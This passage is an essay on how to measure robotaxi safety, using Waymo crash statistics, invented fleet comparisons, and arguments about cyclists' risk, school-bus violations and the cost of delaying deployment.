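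Suppose drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover a tenth of all miles and have half of all crashes. Careful drivers then have the other half over nine tenths of the miles, so their crash rate is 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent of the average. A fleet with 30 percent fewer crashes per mile than average has a positive risk balance, but it crashes about 26 percent more often than careful drivers do, so a careful driver who switched to it would be less safe.

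Waymo's injury rate would pass both tests in this example. But nobody can run the careful-driver test on real crash rates, because there are no good records of how far people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo instead estimates how a simulated driver, unimpaired and watching the danger, would have handled a particular conflict.

Modelling how an attentive human would have driven makes it possible to judge a single crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo said it had used its model to estimate that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (22.5 km/h). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reports that the child had minor injuries. Its investigation is still open.

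The result of comparing an AV with a simulated driver in the same situation depends on when that situation begins. If the simulation starts when a child appears near a school, with the driver already travelling at the AV's speed, it tests reactions but not whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. The comparison therefore leaves out the main ethical decision, which is the choice of speed.

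### A better total with more injured cyclists

A positive risk balance refers to total risk, and cyclists account for only a small part of that total. In the table below, the figures for human drivers come from Waymo's benchmark, and those for the fleet are invented.

| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| With cyclists | 24 | 36 |
| With pedestrians | 34 | 17 |
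| With motorcyclists | 16 | 8 |
| All others | 303 | 91 |
| Total | 377 | 152 |

The fleet has 60 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but cyclists are 50 percent more likely to be in one. If its other crashes stayed the same, the fleet could have 261 cyclist crashes, nearly eleven times the human figure, and its total would still be no worse than that of human drivers. The Bayes principle would favour this fleet over human driving, but someone who cycles everywhere would have good reason to object.

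Publishing separate figures for cyclists, as Waymo does, would show whether a fleet puts them at more risk than human drivers do. It wouldn't show how the fleet weighs cyclists' safety against that of people in cars, because it compares the cars with human drivers and not with other ways the same cars could drive. Suppose that a fleet injures 3 cyclists and 40 people in cars per 100 million miles with one setting, and 6 cyclists and 30 people in cars with another that leaves cyclists less room. Suppose also that both settings are far safer than human driving for everyone. Both would then pass a test that no group may be worse off than with human drivers, so the fleet's owner could choose the second setting even though it doubles the cyclists' risk to reduce the risk to people in cars.

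The fleet would also have to drive about 780 million miles with each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that cyclist injuries had doubled from 3 to 6, at the usual 5 percent significance level. This is nearly three times the distance Waymo has ever driven, and a company would probably change its software many times before driving that far.

### Bad decisions without a crash

Most bad decisions on the road don't end in a crash. Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times after the start of the 2025 school year, and in December the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software. Over 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries. Passing a stopped school bus usually harms nobody, so the injury record doesn't reflect these violations, and few parents would accept it as an answer to them.

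Crash rates also leave out the time that people lose. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and waited for remote staff to confirm what to do, while human drivers honked and drove around them. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, points out that no cars crashed and nobody was injured. The night was therefore a complete success by crash statistics alone, which can't show whether the gain in safety was worth the obstruction.

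### The argument from delay

Some people think these concerns about weights are a distraction that leads to more deaths. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, notes that about 115 Americans a day die on average in crashes with human drivers, and argues that demanding flawless machines slows their adoption and so lets people die. The head of a group representing state road-safety offices made a similar complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing AVs only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

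Waymo's figures make this argument look strong. If a dispute over weights kept its cars off the road for 100 million miles, and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 20 more crashes with a serious injury or death. The fleet has only about one such crash per 100 million miles, so even weights that prevented every one would take about 1.8 billion miles to make up for the delay.

A crash record like Waymo's is a good reason not to ground a fleet while philosophers debate ethical rules such as leximin. Companies and regulators can also act on how the cars weigh risks to different people while the fleet keeps operating. Waymo used a software update to try to change how its cars behave around school buses, and it could adjust the room they leave cyclists in the same way. A regulator could require a company to disclose its weights while its cars stay on the road.

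The argument also assumes that the fleet is known to be safer, but a new company has no record to prove it. To show with 95 percent confidence that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one. For fatal crashes, it would have to drive about 136 million miles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that proving a tolerable accident rate in advance would take an impractical amount of driving, so companies start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Simulation provides some evidence beforehand. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reported that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But a fleet builds a crash record only after people have shared the streets with cars that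 use the chosen ethical weights, so those people can't use the record to decide beforehand whether to accept the weights.

Careless choices can also delay the arrival of safer cars. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes. One involved a Cruise vehicle, and in the other, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Anyone who wants safer cars on the road quickly therefore has a reason to prevent crashes that could end a programme, even if doing so hardly changes the total number of crashes.

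### Why people want machines to be much safer

Slotkin blames the demand for perfection mainly on illusory superiority, people's tendency to think they are better than average. Psychologists have found this tendency among drivers in many countries over several decades. People who overrate their own driving will compare an AV with their inflated view of themselves, so an AV that is only better than the average driver will seem worse than they are.

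This explains part of the demand, but some of these drivers are right to think they are better than average. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each over their lifetimes and a tenth has eleven. The average is two, so nine of the ten are better than average. A fleet that averaged 1.5 crashes per driver would cut total crashes by a quarter but make those nine people less safe, so they have reason to ask for something better than the average even if they judge their own driving accurately.

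People may also care about more than their own chance of a crash. A pedestrian can't choose whether an AV drives down their street, and many people accept less risk from others than they would choose for themselves. A single software error can also affect many cars at once. Waymo had to recall more than 3,000 vehicles over a software error that let them pass stopped school buses, whereas one driver's mistake doesn't spread to other drivers in this way. A low average crash rate is less reassuring if the next update could change how every car drives.
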